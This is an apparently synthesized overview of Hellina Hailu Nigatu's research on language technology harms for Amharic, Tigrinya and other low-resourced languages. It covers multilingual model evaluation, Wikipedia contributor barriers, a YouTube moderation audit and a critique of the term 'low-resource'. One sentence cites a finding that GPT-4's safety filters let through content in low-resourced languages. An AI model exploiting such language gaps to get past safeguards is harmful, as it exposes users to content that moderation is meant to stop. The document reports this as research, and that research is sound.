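# Hellina Hailu Nigatu: education, research and work on language technology harms

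## Education and first research projects, up to 2023

Hellina Hailu Nigatu is an Ethiopian computer scientist who studies how language technology fails people who speak Amharic, Tigrinya and other languages with little digital text. Her doctoral research at the University of California, Berkeley, has covered Wikipedia, YouTube, machine translation and online health information. A 2024 paper reported that Amharic searches on YouTube returned sexual content. Another 2024 paper, on what researchers mean by a "low-resource" language, won an Outstanding Paper Award at EMNLP, a major natural language processing conference.

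The work draws on two branches of computer science. Natural language processing (NLP) builds computer systems that handle human language for tasks such as translation or search. Human-computer interaction (HCI) studies how people use computer systems and how to design systems around their needs. An NLP researcher might measure how accurately a program translates into Amharic, while an HCI researcher might watch an Amharic speaker try to use it for a task.

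Most current language systems learn from examples. A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, learns to predict words from a large body of text, much of it from the web. When there is little text in a language on the web, the model has little to learn from and researchers have little to test it on. Such languages are commonly called "low-resource", a label that covers most African languages, as Nigatu explained in *Understanding Challenges in Contributing to Wikipedia in Amharic, Tigrinya, and Afan Oromo* (2024). Nigatu tends to write "low-resourced", and has since disputed how the field uses the term. The shortage is of data and tools, and even languages with many speakers can have it. *The Less the Merrier?* (Nigatu, Tonja and Kalita, 2023) gave figures of 57 million speakers for Amharic and 9 million for Tigrinya.

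### Education

Nigatu earned an undergraduate degree in electrical and computer engineering at Addis Ababa University and a master's in computer science at Berkeley in 2023. Sarah Chasins and John Canny, both Berkeley computer scientists, became her doctoral advisers. In 2023 she also designed and taught a university course in Addis Ababa.

In 2022 Nigatu won a Computational and Data Science Fellowship from SIGHPC, the high-performance computing group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). She was one of eleven winners that year, according to *Congratulations to Amina Abdullahi!* (2022), a notice from Brown University's Data Science Institute about another winner. The fellowship aims to increase the diversity of students taking graduate degrees in data science and computational science, including women and people from racial and ethnic groups underrepresented in computing. Nigatu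 used hers to build Zeyneb Library, a physical library in memory of her grandmother.

### DyGraph and the police records tool

The first of these projects, DyGraph, was about dynamic graphs, not language. It is a benchmark suite, a standard collection of material that engineers can use to compare computer systems. A graph in this sense is a set of points, or vertices, connected by links, or edges, such as the members of a forum and the messages between them. In a dynamic graph the links change over time, so a program that analyses one has to keep revising its answer.

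The ADA Research Center, a US centre funded by the defence research agency DARPA and the industry consortium SRC, hosts the suite's nine datasets. The smallest records an online forum and has 250 vertices and 850 edges. The one with the most vertices records 30 days of clicks on online advertisements and has 6 million vertices and 16.5 million edges. Another records 32,000 close contacts among 75 patients and staff on a hospital ward over four days. The suite also has a generator that makes artificial dynamic graphs, for use when no real dataset has the size or pattern of change that an engineer wants to test. The centre credits two contributors at Addis Ababa Institute of Technology, Nigatu and Absalat Getachew, and two at the University of Michigan, Andrew McCrabb and Valeria Bertacco. The four published a paper on DyGraph at a 2022 workshop on graph data.

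At Berkeley, Nigatu turned to the problem of extracting information from police records. In 2018 California passed the Right to Know Act, which gave the public access to internal police records on the use of force, sexual assault and official dishonesty. Six news outlets formed the California Reporting Project to request them. By early 2022 the project had 40 outlets, had written to more than 700 agencies and had received over 100,000 records, according to Nieman Lab's *How UC Berkeley computer science students helped build a database* (2022). Processing the files was slow. Lisa Pickoff-White, the project's data lead and the only data reporter at the broadcaster KQED, recruited four Berkeley students, who wrote programs to pick out names, locations and case numbers so that reporters could group related files. Pickoff-White told Nieman Lab that none of the newsrooms could have automated the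 work alone.

Nigatu's own contribution was a document organisation tool (DOT) for sorting police misconduct data. Among other things, it could be used to find duplicate files in a large set of documents. Duplicates can lead a reporter to count the same incident twice. Nigatu demonstrated the tool to investigative journalists at a workshop and showed a class in watchdog reporting at Stanford how to use it.

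Nigatu wrote up the project with Pickoff-White, Canny and Chasins as *Co-Designing for Transparency*, which they presented in Chicago in June 2023 at FAccT, the ACM's conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. In co-design, the people who will use a tool help decide what it should do. This is useful for police files because a programmer can write code to find a case number, but a reporter knows which documents belong together and what would make a match worth a second look.

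Chasins was also leading a project for public defenders, the lawyers who represent people who cannot afford their own. Chasins, Hellerstein and colleagues (2022) noted in *Human-Machine Teaming for Effective Data Work at Scale* that defenders often have less than five hours to prepare a case. The researchers planned software that would let a lawyer extract officers' names from court records, find body-camera frames that may show misconduct, or spot a jurisdiction with an unusual number of incidents, without writing code. Like reporters, defenders knew the subject well but had neither the time nor the engineers to get through the documents.

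### The African Stopwords Project

Meanwhile, Nigatu had begun to work on African languages. Emezue, Nigatu, Thinwa and colleagues (2022) presented *The African Stopwords Project* at AfricaNLP, a workshop on African language processing. Stopwords are words, such as "the" and "of" in English, that are so common and add so little meaning that a program can often discard them before it analyses a text. A program that sorts news stories by topic loses little without them and has less text to process.

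English has had ready-made stopword lists for years, in free software packages such as NLTK and spaCy. Emezue, Nigatu and colleagues (2023) wrote in *The African Stopwords project*, a fuller version of the paper, that to their knowledge no such package supported any African language. They chose thirteen languages to start with and had lists for ten. The Hausa list had 322 words and the kiSwahili list 103, but isiZulu had 29 and Somali 30. Seven of the ten lists drew on a collection that Rachael Tatman had published in 2017, so at this stage the project was mostly gathering scattered lists into one place. Igbo, Shona and Amharic had no list yet. The paper left Amharic, one of the main languages in Nigatu's later research, for future work.

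A longer list is not necessarily better, because whether a word can be dropped depends on the language, the subject and the task. A program that sorts articles by topic can ignore "not", but removing the word would make a program that judges whether a review is favourable unreliable. Emezue and colleagues therefore planned to collect text in each language from many subject areas, use statistics to propose candidates, and have human reviewers approve each word before publication. One of the statistics they named was TF-IDF, which multiplies a word's frequency in a document by a measure of its rarity across the whole collection. This measure is usually log(N/n), where N is the number of documents and n is the number that contain the word. If a word appears in every document, n equals N, so the logarithm and the score are both zero, however often the word occurs. Words that score near zero are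 good candidates for the list.

The project is also the clearest evidence of Nigatu's link with Masakhane, a research community for African language processing whose isiZulu name it translates roughly as "We build together". The 2023 version lists Nigatu second of 22 authors and gives Masakhane as their affiliation. The word lists and code are in Masakhane's online repository. Other researchers used the lists, along with two other Masakhane datasets, in *Text Categorization Can Enhance Domain-Agnostic Stopword Extraction* (2024), a paper on finding stopwords automatically.

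### The Less the Merrier?

Stopword lists are small and checked by hand, but by 2023 most of the field's attention had gone to multilingual language models, which handle dozens of languages in a single system. Researchers hoped that a language with little text would benefit from what the model learned from the others. Nigatu experienced some of the limits of this approach directly when she entered a 2023 contest on translation into eleven Indigenous languages of the Americas with Atnafu Lambebo Tonja, Jugal Kalita and three other researchers. The best of the team's three methods beat the baseline in three of the eleven languages.

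Nigatu and Tonja contributed equally to *The Less the Merrier?*, which addressed what earlier researchers had called the "curse of multilinguality". In a model of fixed size, adding languages stops helping after a certain point because they all share its capacity. Nigatu and colleagues asked whether models with fewer languages, chosen and built by the communities who speak them, would represent those languages better.

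They first surveyed which languages existing models covered. XLM-R, a widely used general model, covered 100 languages, of which 55 were Indo-European and two came from Niger-Congo, the family that includes Swahili and Yoruba. LLaMA, which Meta had released in 2023, was trained overwhelmingly on English, and the other languages in its training data, all European, made up less than 4.5% of the text. AfroLM, a community-centred model for 23 African languages, had far better coverage but still lacked most of the languages spoken in the countries it served.

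The main experiment tested whether a model represents different languages separately. A model turns each sentence into a long list of numbers, and sentences it treats as similar get similar lists. The researchers fed in sentences from several related languages, plotted the lists as points in two dimensions, and looked for clusters. Because reducing the data to two dimensions can make separate groups appear to overlap, they also ran K-Means, an algorithm that sorts points into a set number of groups by distance, and compared the groups with the true languages. They reported the match as an F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect match and combines the share of sentences in each group that belong there with the share of each language's sentences that ended up in the right group.

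This test covered five models. XLM-R and mBERT were general models, trained on 100 and 104 languages respectively. AfroLM, IndicBERT (12 Indian languages) and AraBERT (Arabic only) counted as community-centred.

| Languages or dialects to separate | AfroLM | IndicBERT | AraBERT | XLM-R | mBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semitic | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| Cushitic | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
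| Bantu | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| Indo-Iranian | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Romance | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| Arabic dialects | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Tigrinya dialects | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.30 |

AfroLM and IndicBERT were well ahead on the language families they were made for. The comparison between AfroLM and XLM-R is the most informative because both had 270 million parameters, but AfroLM covered far fewer languages. Covering fewer languages cannot be the whole explanation, though. AraBERT covered only Arabic and still did worse than XLM-R on the Semitic languages, the family Arabic belongs to. AfroLM also scored 0.71 on Indo-Iranian languages, which were outside its African focus, more than double the score of either general model. Every model failed on dialects. Most scores were about what random guessing among three Tigrinya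 dialects or four Arabic ones would give if the dialects were equally common.

Amharic and Tigrinya both use the Ge'ez script, as do several other languages of Ethiopia and Eritrea. The maps for mBERT, AraBERT and IndicBERT showed the two languages grouped together and Arabic elsewhere, which suggests that these models were sorting by script. AfroLM and XLM-R separated Amharic from Tigrinya, although neither model had any Tigrinya in its training data. Where AfroLM did place a Tigrinya sentence near the Amharic group, it was close to its own Amharic translation, so the placement seems to reflect meaning.

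There was weaker evidence that tidy clusters led to better results on practical tasks. The researchers tested the same five models on named entity recognition, which finds dates and the names of people, organisations and places in a text. AfroLM came first in four of five Bantu languages, but by small margins, such as 87.6 against 87.5 for XLM-R in Swahili and 86.3 against 84.6 in isiZulu. XLM-R came first in Kinyarwanda. The general models led by eight points or more in Spanish, Catalan and Italian, while IndicBERT, oddly, had the top score in French. Nigatu and colleagues acknowledged that they could not tell whether clean separation causes better performance.

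They also tested two language models, OpenAI's GPT-3 and the open model BLOOM. They gave each model 15 prompts, on subjects from Bible verses to COVID-19 and the Battle of Adwa, eight times in each of six languages, and collected 1,440 responses in total. They then used a language identification program to check whether each response was in the language of its prompt. GPT-3 responded in the right language more than 90% of the time for English, Spanish, French and Italian, 77% for Amharic and 45% for Tigrinya. When it failed to respond in Tigrinya, about half of the responses were in Amharic and most of the rest were in English. BLOOM's rates were 80% for Amharic and 43% for Tigrinya, and its output included strings of repeated characters and fragments of web-page code such as "emailuser".

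Those percentages overstate how well both models did, because the program checked only which language a response was in. When the researchers read the Amharic and Tigrinya output, they found no coherent sentence or phrase, even in the responses that had passed the check.

GPT-3 dates from 2020 and mBERT from 2018, and later systems have replaced them, so the scores don't show how well a current model writes Amharic. The comparison was also limited at the time, because the researchers lacked the computing power for the larger versions of several models and had no community-centred text generator to compare with GPT-3 and BLOOM. Two candidates, one for the Nordic languages and one for Arabic, appeared only after they had submitted the paper.

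In December 2023, Nigatu presented two posters and moderated a discussion at EMNLP in Singapore. Google and ACM-W, the ACM's organisation for women in computing, provided travel funding. She recalled in a note for ACM-W that the conference was her first chance to meet some of her collaborators in person.

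## Studies of Wikipedia contributors and YouTube users, 2023 and 2024

*The Less the Merrier?* examined how models represent languages. In two studies published in 2024, Nigatu turned to the people who use these languages online. For the first, she watched newcomers try to write Wikipedia articles in Amharic, Tigrinya and Afan Oromo. For the second, she interviewed Amharic-speaking YouTube users and examined the site's search results and recommendations.

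### Wikipedia in Amharic, Tigrinya and Afan Oromo

*Low-resourced Languages and Online Knowledge Repositories* (Nigatu, Canny and Chasins, 2024) investigated what stops people from contributing to the Afan Oromo, Amharic and Tigrinya editions of Wikipedia, which volunteers write and maintain. The three languages are among the four most widely spoken first languages in Ethiopia. Afan Oromo uses the Latin alphabet, unlike the other two. The researchers presented the study in May 2024 at CHI, a major conference on human-computer interaction. Nigatu's website also lists an earlier paper by the same three researchers, on people who create content in low-resourced languages, at the African conference AfriCHI in 2023.

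Wikipedia's own statistics showed how few volunteers there were. The researchers included Arabic and English for comparison.

| Edition | Articles | Edits per month | Active editors | Active editors per million speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tigrinya | 304 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Afan Oromo | 1,048 | 63 | 2 | 0.1 |
| Amharic | 15,039 | 798 | 7 | 0.3 |
| Arabic | 653,195 | 409,307 | 823 | 2 |
| English | 5,779,516 | 3,256,712 | 30,205 | 27 |

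These article counts overstate how much content the editions contain. The researchers downloaded the editions and found duplicate text under 6,745 of 22,887 Amharic titles and 277 of 709 Tigrinya titles. Most of the remaining articles in all three languages had only one or two sentences. Thousands of the Amharic ones were near-empty pages for individual years, with two or three pages for the same year because contributors had spelled "Gregorian calendar" differently or left it out. The Amharic main page featured an article on the Big Mac, although Ethiopia has no McDonald's. Awra Amba, a well-known Ethiopian community, had articles in five languages, none of them Ethiopian. Poor articles also affect people who never visit Wikipedia, because developers use its text to train language models.

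To find out what troubled established contributors, the researchers collected all the forum discussions from the three editions, 86 threads going back to 2005. Seventy were in the Amharic edition. The researchers used thematic analysis, labelling passages and grouping the labels into themes. Nigatu, a native Amharic speaker with some Tigrinya, did the labelling, and an Afan Oromo speaker translated the posts in that language.

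Many of the complaints were about typing and reading the Ge'ez script. After one update to the site, contributors could not type Amharic in the new interface. Others found the default font too heavy to read comfortably. The font's designer, who did not read Amharic, thought they were asking for a bold version, and clearing up the misunderstanding took several rounds of messages.

Spelling caused more lasting trouble. Amharic has several letters for some sounds, so the same word can have several spellings. One contributor said the name and title of the emperor Haile Selassie could be written in 182 ways. Some contributors wanted Wikipedia's search to handle the variants. Others wanted a single standard spelling, but one contributor opposed this, saying the language would lose some of its character. A contributor working in Afan Oromo created articles and later found that they already existed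 under misspelled titles.

### Watching new contributors

Because forum posts come only from people who have stayed long enough to post, Nigatu observed 14 people for the second part of the study, ten of whom had never written for Wikipedia. Six wrote in Amharic, four in Tigrinya and four in Afan Oromo. Each shared a screen with Nigatu and talked through what they were doing as they wrote an article on a subject of their choice, then answered questions about it. The sessions lasted from 48 minutes to just over two hours. This method, known as contextual inquiry, lets the researcher see small obstacles that people might forget to mention in an interview.

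One participant, a language teacher, wanted to write an article in Tigrinya. He created an account, followed a link on the main page to a page that did not exist, and decided to create it. His Tigrinya keyboard would not work on Wikipedia, so he restarted his computer, which took half an hour. Wikipedia then rejected his edit because it had blocked his internet address. He was using a virtual private network (VPN), which sends a user's traffic through another computer, and he lost his internet connection when he turned it off. Once he was back online, he found a very short article to expand, but he was still blocked. He then wrote his text in Microsoft Word and tried to paste it into Wikipedia, but this failed too. He saved the file and said he would try again some other time.

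Four other participants ran into the same block. They used VPNs because their internet provider had blocked services such as Telegram, a messaging app popular in Ethiopia. Only one of the five could continue by turning the VPN off. Blocking internet addresses is a standard security measure, but here it kept out people trying to get around restrictions unrelated to Wikipedia.

Wikipedia expects articles to cite published sources, but six of the 14 participants struggled to find any for their subject. One wanted to expand a short Amharic article about Sazat, a town in the northern region of Tigray, where there had recently been a war. His first Google search returned pages about the war. The second returned YouTube videos with a similar-sounding phrase in their descriptions, and two more returned nothing, so he chose another subject.

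Better search would only partly solve this, since much of the material is in printed books or was never written in the local language. A university lecturer explained that researchers collect questionnaires in Tigrinya or Amharic, then translate the results into English for publication. Even when local-language sources exist, Wikipedia editors may reject them. A history professor once submitted an article on a famous Ethiopian to the English Wikipedia, but editors rejected it because they could not read its Amharic sources.

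Participants also used machine translation for single words or whole passages, and had to correct much of the output. One was translating an English article about *Gumaa*, an Oromo way of resolving conflict after a homicide, and the Afan Oromo output described it as a "death institution". Another was working on an article about a Muslim ruler who had married another man's daughter, and the Amharic output said that he had married his own daughter. The software also spelled the word "highland" in Ge'ez letters instead of translating it. Amharic speakers use that word for bottled water, after the first company to sell it in Ethiopia.

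Dates were another problem because the Ethiopian calendar has 13 months. The translation tools did not convert dates, so participants converted them by hand, dropped the day, or added a note saying which calendar they were using. These sessions took place before 2024 and are a poor guide to how accurate translation is now, but they show the kinds of mistakes contributors had to catch.

Nigatu and colleagues listed spellcheck alongside translation as a tool whose errors waste contributors' time. Most of the spelling problems they described in detail had other causes, such as dialect differences and the way Ge'ez keyboards work. Participants typed on Latin keyboards with software that turned combinations of keys into Ge'ez letters, and a single letter could take three keystrokes. With most of these programs, a vowel typed after a consonant changed the consonant's form. To write the vowel as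 a separate letter, people typed a space and the vowel, then went back to delete the space. Some forgot to do this or made a mistake, which left the word misspelled.

The researchers acknowledged that some of these difficulties may have come from inexperience. They did not observe newcomers to the English Wikipedia, who also have to learn how to add a footnote or a picture. However, newcomers writing in English do not have to struggle with the keyboard or convert dates from another calendar. Experienced contributors had also raised the typing and spelling problems on the forums, so practice alone is unlikely to remove them.

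The researchers proposed several specific remedies. Search could match words by sound, so that readers would find an article under any of its spellings. Translation tools could convert dates between calendars, or translate their output back into the original language so that writers could spot changes in meaning. Voice input could help people who find typing slow, although speech recognition in these languages was still weak. The researchers did not build or test any of these. They argued that communities should decide for themselves whether to put their knowledge on Wikipedia, rather than be kept off it by poor design.

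The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit behind Wikipedia, named the study Best Student Paper in its 2025 Research Award of the Year, after reviewing more than 200 publications from 2024. It cited the study's insights into how to improve the experience of contributors to low-resourced Wikipedias. Nigatu also presented the study at one of the Foundation's online research showcases.

### Amharic searches on YouTube

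Amharic speakers can find far more on YouTube than on Wikipedia, but looking for it can expose them to material they did not want. Nigatu studied this problem with Inioluwa Deborah Raji, a Berkeley researcher and senior fellow at Mozilla. They reported early findings at a workshop on online abuse in *Auditing YouTube Content Moderation in Low Resource Language Settings* (Nigatu and Raji, 2023). The full study followed in June 2024 at FAccT, where Nigatu had presented the police records work a year earlier.

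YouTube's rules on sexual content apply worldwide. Automated systems flag most of the offending material, and human reviewers check it. In *I Searched for a Religious Song in Amharic and Got Sexual Content*, Nigatu and Raji (2024) used a transparency report that Google had published under European law to examine which languages these reviewers worked in. About 89% worked in English. Only 363, or about 2%, worked in a language other than English, Spanish, Portuguese, French, German or Italian. The report covered only the official languages of the European Union, so it gave no figure for Amharic.

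The researchers first interviewed 15 Amharic-speaking women, most of them in Ethiopia. They recruited only women because they expected women to be the most affected. All of them used YouTube for study and entertainment, and several said no other single site could replace it. But many said searching in Amharic was frustrating. A missing space could spoil a search, and all but one had received results in unrelated languages such as Russian or Hindi.

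The women came across sexual videos while searching for Amharic films, music and literature, and for the names of Ethiopian artists. The paper's title comes from a woman who searched for a religious song before her morning prayer. YouTube had also recommended such videos to two of the women after they watched something innocent, such as a talk show. One woman kept three Google accounts, for religious, educational and casual viewing, so that disturbing videos would not turn up during a sermon or a lecture.

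Reporting the videos rarely seemed to help. YouTube told two women that it had removed a video they reported, and told another that it did not consider the video harmful. Others heard nothing back. One participant, who had worked as a content moderator for a large social media company, had lost hope in such systems. She suspected that material in Ethiopian languages got less priority, perhaps because automated tools failed or too few users reported it.

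### Search results and recommendations

To see what YouTube returned, the researchers ran searches between December 2022 and April 2023. They compiled about 30 harmless queries from popular searches in Ethiopia and earlier studies of search engines, and ran them in Ge'ez and Latin letters, since Amharic speakers use both online. They collected the top 50 results for each query with the location set in turn to Ethiopia, the United States, the United Kingdom, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. To limit the effect of personal history, they did not sign in, used a private browser window and cleared its data before every query. This produced 9,313 search results, and Nigatu opened and labelled every video.

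Of the 31 queries in Latin letters, 19 returned sexual videos, each with two to ten in the top 50 results. Of the 31 in Ge'ez, 17 returned sexual videos, with up to twelve for a single query. The Ge'ez query that returned the most was the name of a children's programme. For "doctor" in Ge'ez, the first four results were a medical channel, two talk shows and a news channel, and the fifth was a sexual video.

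Searches for "doctor" returned so many explicit videos because some channels gave their presenters the title "Dr." and claimed to offer health advice. Others added the names of famous people or television programmes to their descriptions so their videos would appear in popular searches. This gave the search system some basis for treating the videos as relevant. To remove them, YouTube would have had to recognise that their Amharic was explicit.

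Many of the YouTube videos that Nigatu and Raji studied paired an ordinary picture of a woman with explicit Amharic text, or an innocuous scene with explicit Amharic speech. Some had a harmless description in English and an explicit one in Amharic. A moderator who did not understand Amharic, or software that judged mainly by the pictures and the English text, could easily miss the explicit content. Nigatu and Raji had no access to YouTube's moderation systems, so this explanation is an inference from the videos that stayed up. They allowed that other factors might have contributed.

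The researchers then opened the sexual videos they had found and recorded the 3,336 videos YouTube recommended next. With the location set to Ethiopia, 45% of the recommendations were also sexual. The share was 38% for the United Kingdom, 36% for the United Arab Emirates, 19% for the United States and 16% for Saudi Arabia. These figures apply only to someone who has already opened a sexual video. The category included recordings of sexual abuse, but also scenes from films and footage of animals mating. One channel posted only sexual videos in Amharic and carried YouTube's verification mark. When the researchers opened one of its videos, every recommended video came from the same channel.

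Nigatu and Raji also analysed 406 comments on three popular videos from the most-viewed channel. Some commenters believed the presenter was a real doctor, and one described a medical condition and asked for advice. Of the few who gave their location, about half were in the Middle East, and some appeared to be migrant domestic workers. Nigatu and Raji worried that women with little access to healthcare might rely on such channels and reveal personal details in public. Nigatu later examined health information again in a study of online searches.

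### How far the evidence goes

Nigatu and Raji did not estimate how common sexual videos are on YouTube in Amharic, and their data could not support an estimate. When they found a sexual video, they added harmless tags from it to their list of queries. This was a good way to find more, but it means that 19 out of 31 is not the chance that an ordinary search will return a sexual video. They also did not compare their results with those for any other language, so the study cannot show that Amharic speakers see more of this material than English speakers do. Earlier research by Mozilla, however, had found that people who did not speak English were the most exposed to videos they regretted watching.

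All the interviewees had at least started a university degree, so they were not typical of Ethiopian women. Nigatu, the only Amharic speaker on the project, interviewed the women, translated their answers and labelled the videos. Raji discussed the labels and themes with her every week, but no second Amharic speaker labelled the videos independently, so there is no measure of how often two people would agree on what broke the rules.

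Disagreement over borderline videos would change the percentages more than the main finding. The researchers saw explicit videos near the top of the results for harmless searches, as the women had described. YouTube was also recommending more of them and had verified some of the channels. Showing that the videos broke YouTube's own rules and were still on the site is enough to establish that its enforcement had failed in these cases.

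Other evidence at the time suggested that the problem extended beyond one site. Nigatu and Raji cited research showing that automated tools for detecting hate speech and judging sentiment performed poorly in African languages. Work on Amharic moderation had concentrated on political hate speech on Twitter, which would be of limited use against sexual videos. They also cited a 2023 paper by Zheng-Xin Yong, Cristina Menghini and Stephen Bach, which found that the safety filters of OpenAI's language model GPT-4 let through content in low-resourced languages that they would normally block.

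Nigatu and Raji recommended that platforms acknowledge how poorly their systems work in such languages and develop moderation that accounts for local culture. Several of the women had asked who decides what counts as harmful, and one felt that platforms applied only their own idea of right and wrong. The researchers also warned against punishing marginalised communities too heavily, which could happen if a company responds to weak detection by removing anything it cannot understand. They did not say how many Amharic-speaking moderators YouTube should hire or what error rate would be acceptable.

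They proposed that governments use an oversight agency to require platforms to disclose how their policies account for the languages of each country where they operate. They also suggested training charities that work with women, children and migrant workers in how to use such sites safely. Nigatu presented the findings in a lightning talk at the Black in AI event at the 2024 NeurIPS machine learning conference, and that year also wrote an essay with Zeerak Talat on exploitation as the root of bad online experiences.

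## What "low-resource" means and how to judge harm, 2024

Nigatu spent the summer of 2024 as a visiting student at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi, working with Monojit Choudhury, a professor of NLP. Her studies of Wikipedia and YouTube had both dealt with "low-resourced" languages, and she and Choudhury examined what researchers mean by such labels. They wrote *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) with Thamar Solorio, Benjamin Rosman and Atnafu Lambebo Tonja. Tonja had worked with Nigatu on *The Less the Merrier?* and was also visiting MBZUAI that year. In November the paper won an Outstanding Paper Award at EMNLP in Miami.

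### How researchers use the term

The researchers searched leading NLP and speech-processing conferences for papers with "low-resource" or "under-resource" in the title or abstract, and found 868. They labelled 541 by hand to identify those about real languages with few resources, then drew 150 of these at random, dated from 2017 to 2023. For each paper, they noted how it defined the term, which languages it covered and what other difficulties it mentioned. If a paper gave no definition, they inferred one from the difficulties it described. They grouped their notes by thematic analysis.

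About 65% of the papers were about languages that their writers considered low-resource, but some used the term in ways that had little to do with neglected languages. About 27% concerned tasks or subjects with little labelled data (examples that people have annotated with the right answer), and 12% created an artificial shortage by holding back data, for instance from a well-supplied language. Some papers fell into more than one category.

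The definitions of "low-resource" in the 150 papers drew on four aspects of a language's situation. The first was socio-political, including whether there is money to collect data and whether schools, governments and the media use the language. The second was resources, which the researchers defined as people and equipment, such as native speakers, linguists, NLP researchers and digital devices. The third was artifacts, such as grammatical descriptions, software and data. The researchers classed data as an artifact because somebody has to produce it. The fourth was agency, or how much say speakers have in what engineers build for their language.

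A project on Kanien'kéha, the Mohawk language, shows why agency matters. Its researchers recorded 24 hours of speech, but community members said it would be inappropriate to use the voices of speakers who had died. This left one speaker's recordings, and the finished collection was about three and a half hours long. Judging the project only by the amount of data would overlook that it did what the community asked.

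Nigatu and colleagues argued that these aspects affect one another. Political and economic conditions limit how many speakers and trained researchers a language has, which in turn limits its data and tools. Until 1948, for example, US federal policy forced Indigenous children to assimilate and punished them for speaking their languages. Such policies partly caused today's lack of Cherokee speakers.

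Data was the most common criterion in the papers, but the kind of data varied. Lack of labelled data was the most frequent, at about 40%, while lack of online data accounted for 7% and lack of digitised text for 2%. One paper set a cutoff at around 10,000 verses. Another called languages low-resource if they had too little data to train a deep learning model, a threshold that depends on current training methods.

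### Languages in the same data class

In 2020 Choudhury helped devise a scheme that sorts languages into six classes by how much labelled and unlabelled data they have. To see what such a scheme leaves out, the researchers profiled two languages from each of the bottom three classes. They took the ratings for vitality and digital support from Ethnologue, a catalogue of the world's languages. Its digital support scale runs from "still" (no sign of support) through "emerging", "ascending" and "vital" to "thriving".

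| Language | Main country or territory | Data class | Vitality | Digital support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numma-guhooni | Kenya | Left Behinds | Endangered | Still |
| Warlpiri | Australia | Left Behinds | Stable | Emerging |
| Cherokee | United States | Scraping-Bys | Endangered | Vital |
| Kalaallisut | Greenland | Scraping-Bys | Institutional | Ascending |
| isiZulu | South Africa | Hopefuls | Institutional | Vital |
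| Konkani | India | Hopefuls | Institutional | Vital |

Warlpiri and Numma-guhooni both have very little data, but Warlpiri has four times as many speakers, a program for exploring its dictionary, and an education trust through which the community supports the language. Numma-guhooni speakers have largely assimilated into bigger ethnic groups, and the younger generation mostly learns Kiswahili. After independence, Kenya made English the official language of formal sectors and Kiswahili the national language, so most of the country's media and digital text is in English or Kiswahili. The 2010 constitution moved towards preserving native languages, but the government did not provide enough money for this.

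The two languages therefore need different help. More text in Numma-guhooni would not help much if soon nobody could read it. The researchers suggested apps that teach the language and software that translates between it and the dominant local languages.

Cherokee has better digital support than Kalaallisut, although only about 2,000 of the Cherokee Nation's 300,000 people speak it, while Kalaallisut has about 50,000 speakers and is Greenland's official language. The researchers argued that work on Cherokee should focus on reviving and preserving the language, and that collecting more data from its few speakers might not solve the problem. Collecting digital data makes more sense for Kalaallisut, which already has government funding and is used in schools.

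### Achilles and the tortoise

The title refers to a paradox of the Greek philosopher Zeno, in which Achilles races a tortoise that has a head start. Each time he reaches the point where the tortoise was, it has moved on, so it seems he can never catch up. Nigatu and colleagues compared well-studied languages to the tortoise and neglected ones to Achilles. If researchers keep trying to give every language what English already has, the neglected languages will always be behind, because English will have gained more by then.

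As the researchers acknowledged, a real Achilles overtakes the tortoise, because he is faster and so closes the head start in a finite time. A language with little text has no such advantage in speed over English. If English gains text faster, the gap grows, and there is no paradox to explain. The analogy works better as a criticism of how "low-resource" is defined. If "low" means less text than English currently has, a language can gain a great deal of text and still never stop being low-resource.

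The researchers mainly recommended saying what a language is short of. They offered terms such as "expert-constrained" for a language that few linguists or researchers work on, and "politically-disadvantaged" for one that political forces keep out of the media and government. For other shortages, they pointed to existing scales. They accepted that one precise term may not fit a study of dozens of languages, but said its authors should still document what they mean. They also asked conferences to reduce costs for researchers from these communities, and asked companies to subsidise local work. Their list has terms for three of the four aspects but none for agency, although they considered agency common to the other three.

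Nigatu has often written "low-resourced", though this paper mostly used "low-resource" for brevity. The "-ed" suggests that people have failed to supply something, while "low-resource" can sound like a property of the language. This fits what she told MBZUAI (2024), that nothing innate makes a language low-resource and that the way people design systems excludes it. She had seen the effects when she tried language models in Amharic and Tigrinya. The models sometimes produced toxic output and sometimes did not cover the languages at all. But readers still can't tell from the "-ed" what is missing, and other researchers use "low-resourced" without meaning to make this point.

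Earlier papers had also expressed dissatisfaction with both terms. *Endangered Languages are not Low-Resourced* (2021) argued that researchers used "low-resourced" for almost anything except English, sometimes to make a mediocre paper look more interesting. *Contextualising Levels of Language Resourcedness that affect NLP tasks* (2023) asked whether only the amount and availability of resources mattered. Nigatu and colleagues added a systematic analysis of how the field used the term.

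### What a count of data still offers

A single measure has advantages. DW, the German broadcaster, compared Dutch with Amharic, which has a similar number of first-language speakers. Dutch appeared almost 700 times more in Common Crawl, a collection of web pages that developers use to train language models. The comparison shows the size of the gap and rules out the number of speakers as its cause. Anyone can repeat the count to check whether the gap has narrowed. For an engineer deciding whether a language has enough text to train a model, the amount of data may be the most important fact.

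Nigatu had used this kind of measure herself. In the Wikipedia study, published six months earlier, she and her colleagues defined low-resourced languages simply as those without much data online.

However, the same amount of text is not equally useful in every language. Inuktitut, an Inuit language of Canada, builds words from many parts, so even in a large collection many words appear only once or a few times. A model therefore has fewer examples of each word to learn from than it would in English. Inconsistent spelling has a similar effect, because it splits the examples of one word among several forms. Nigatu later studied this problem in Amharic translation.

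The six profiles are weaker evidence against data classes than they look. The "Left Behinds" contain 88% of the world's languages, so we would expect any two of them to differ in other respects. The researchers also noticed that differences shrank in the higher classes, and in the table isiZulu and Konkani have identical ratings. A finer scale might separate some of the languages at the bottom, but it would not show that children had stopped learning a language, as a measure of vitality can.

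The researchers kept the data classes among their recommended terms, but only as a measure of data. They objected to treating this measure as a description of a language's whole situation. They did not test whether more precise labels lead to better decisions, and they acknowledged that 150 papers could not represent every use of "low-resource" or show how the term had changed.

### Judging technology by what people can do

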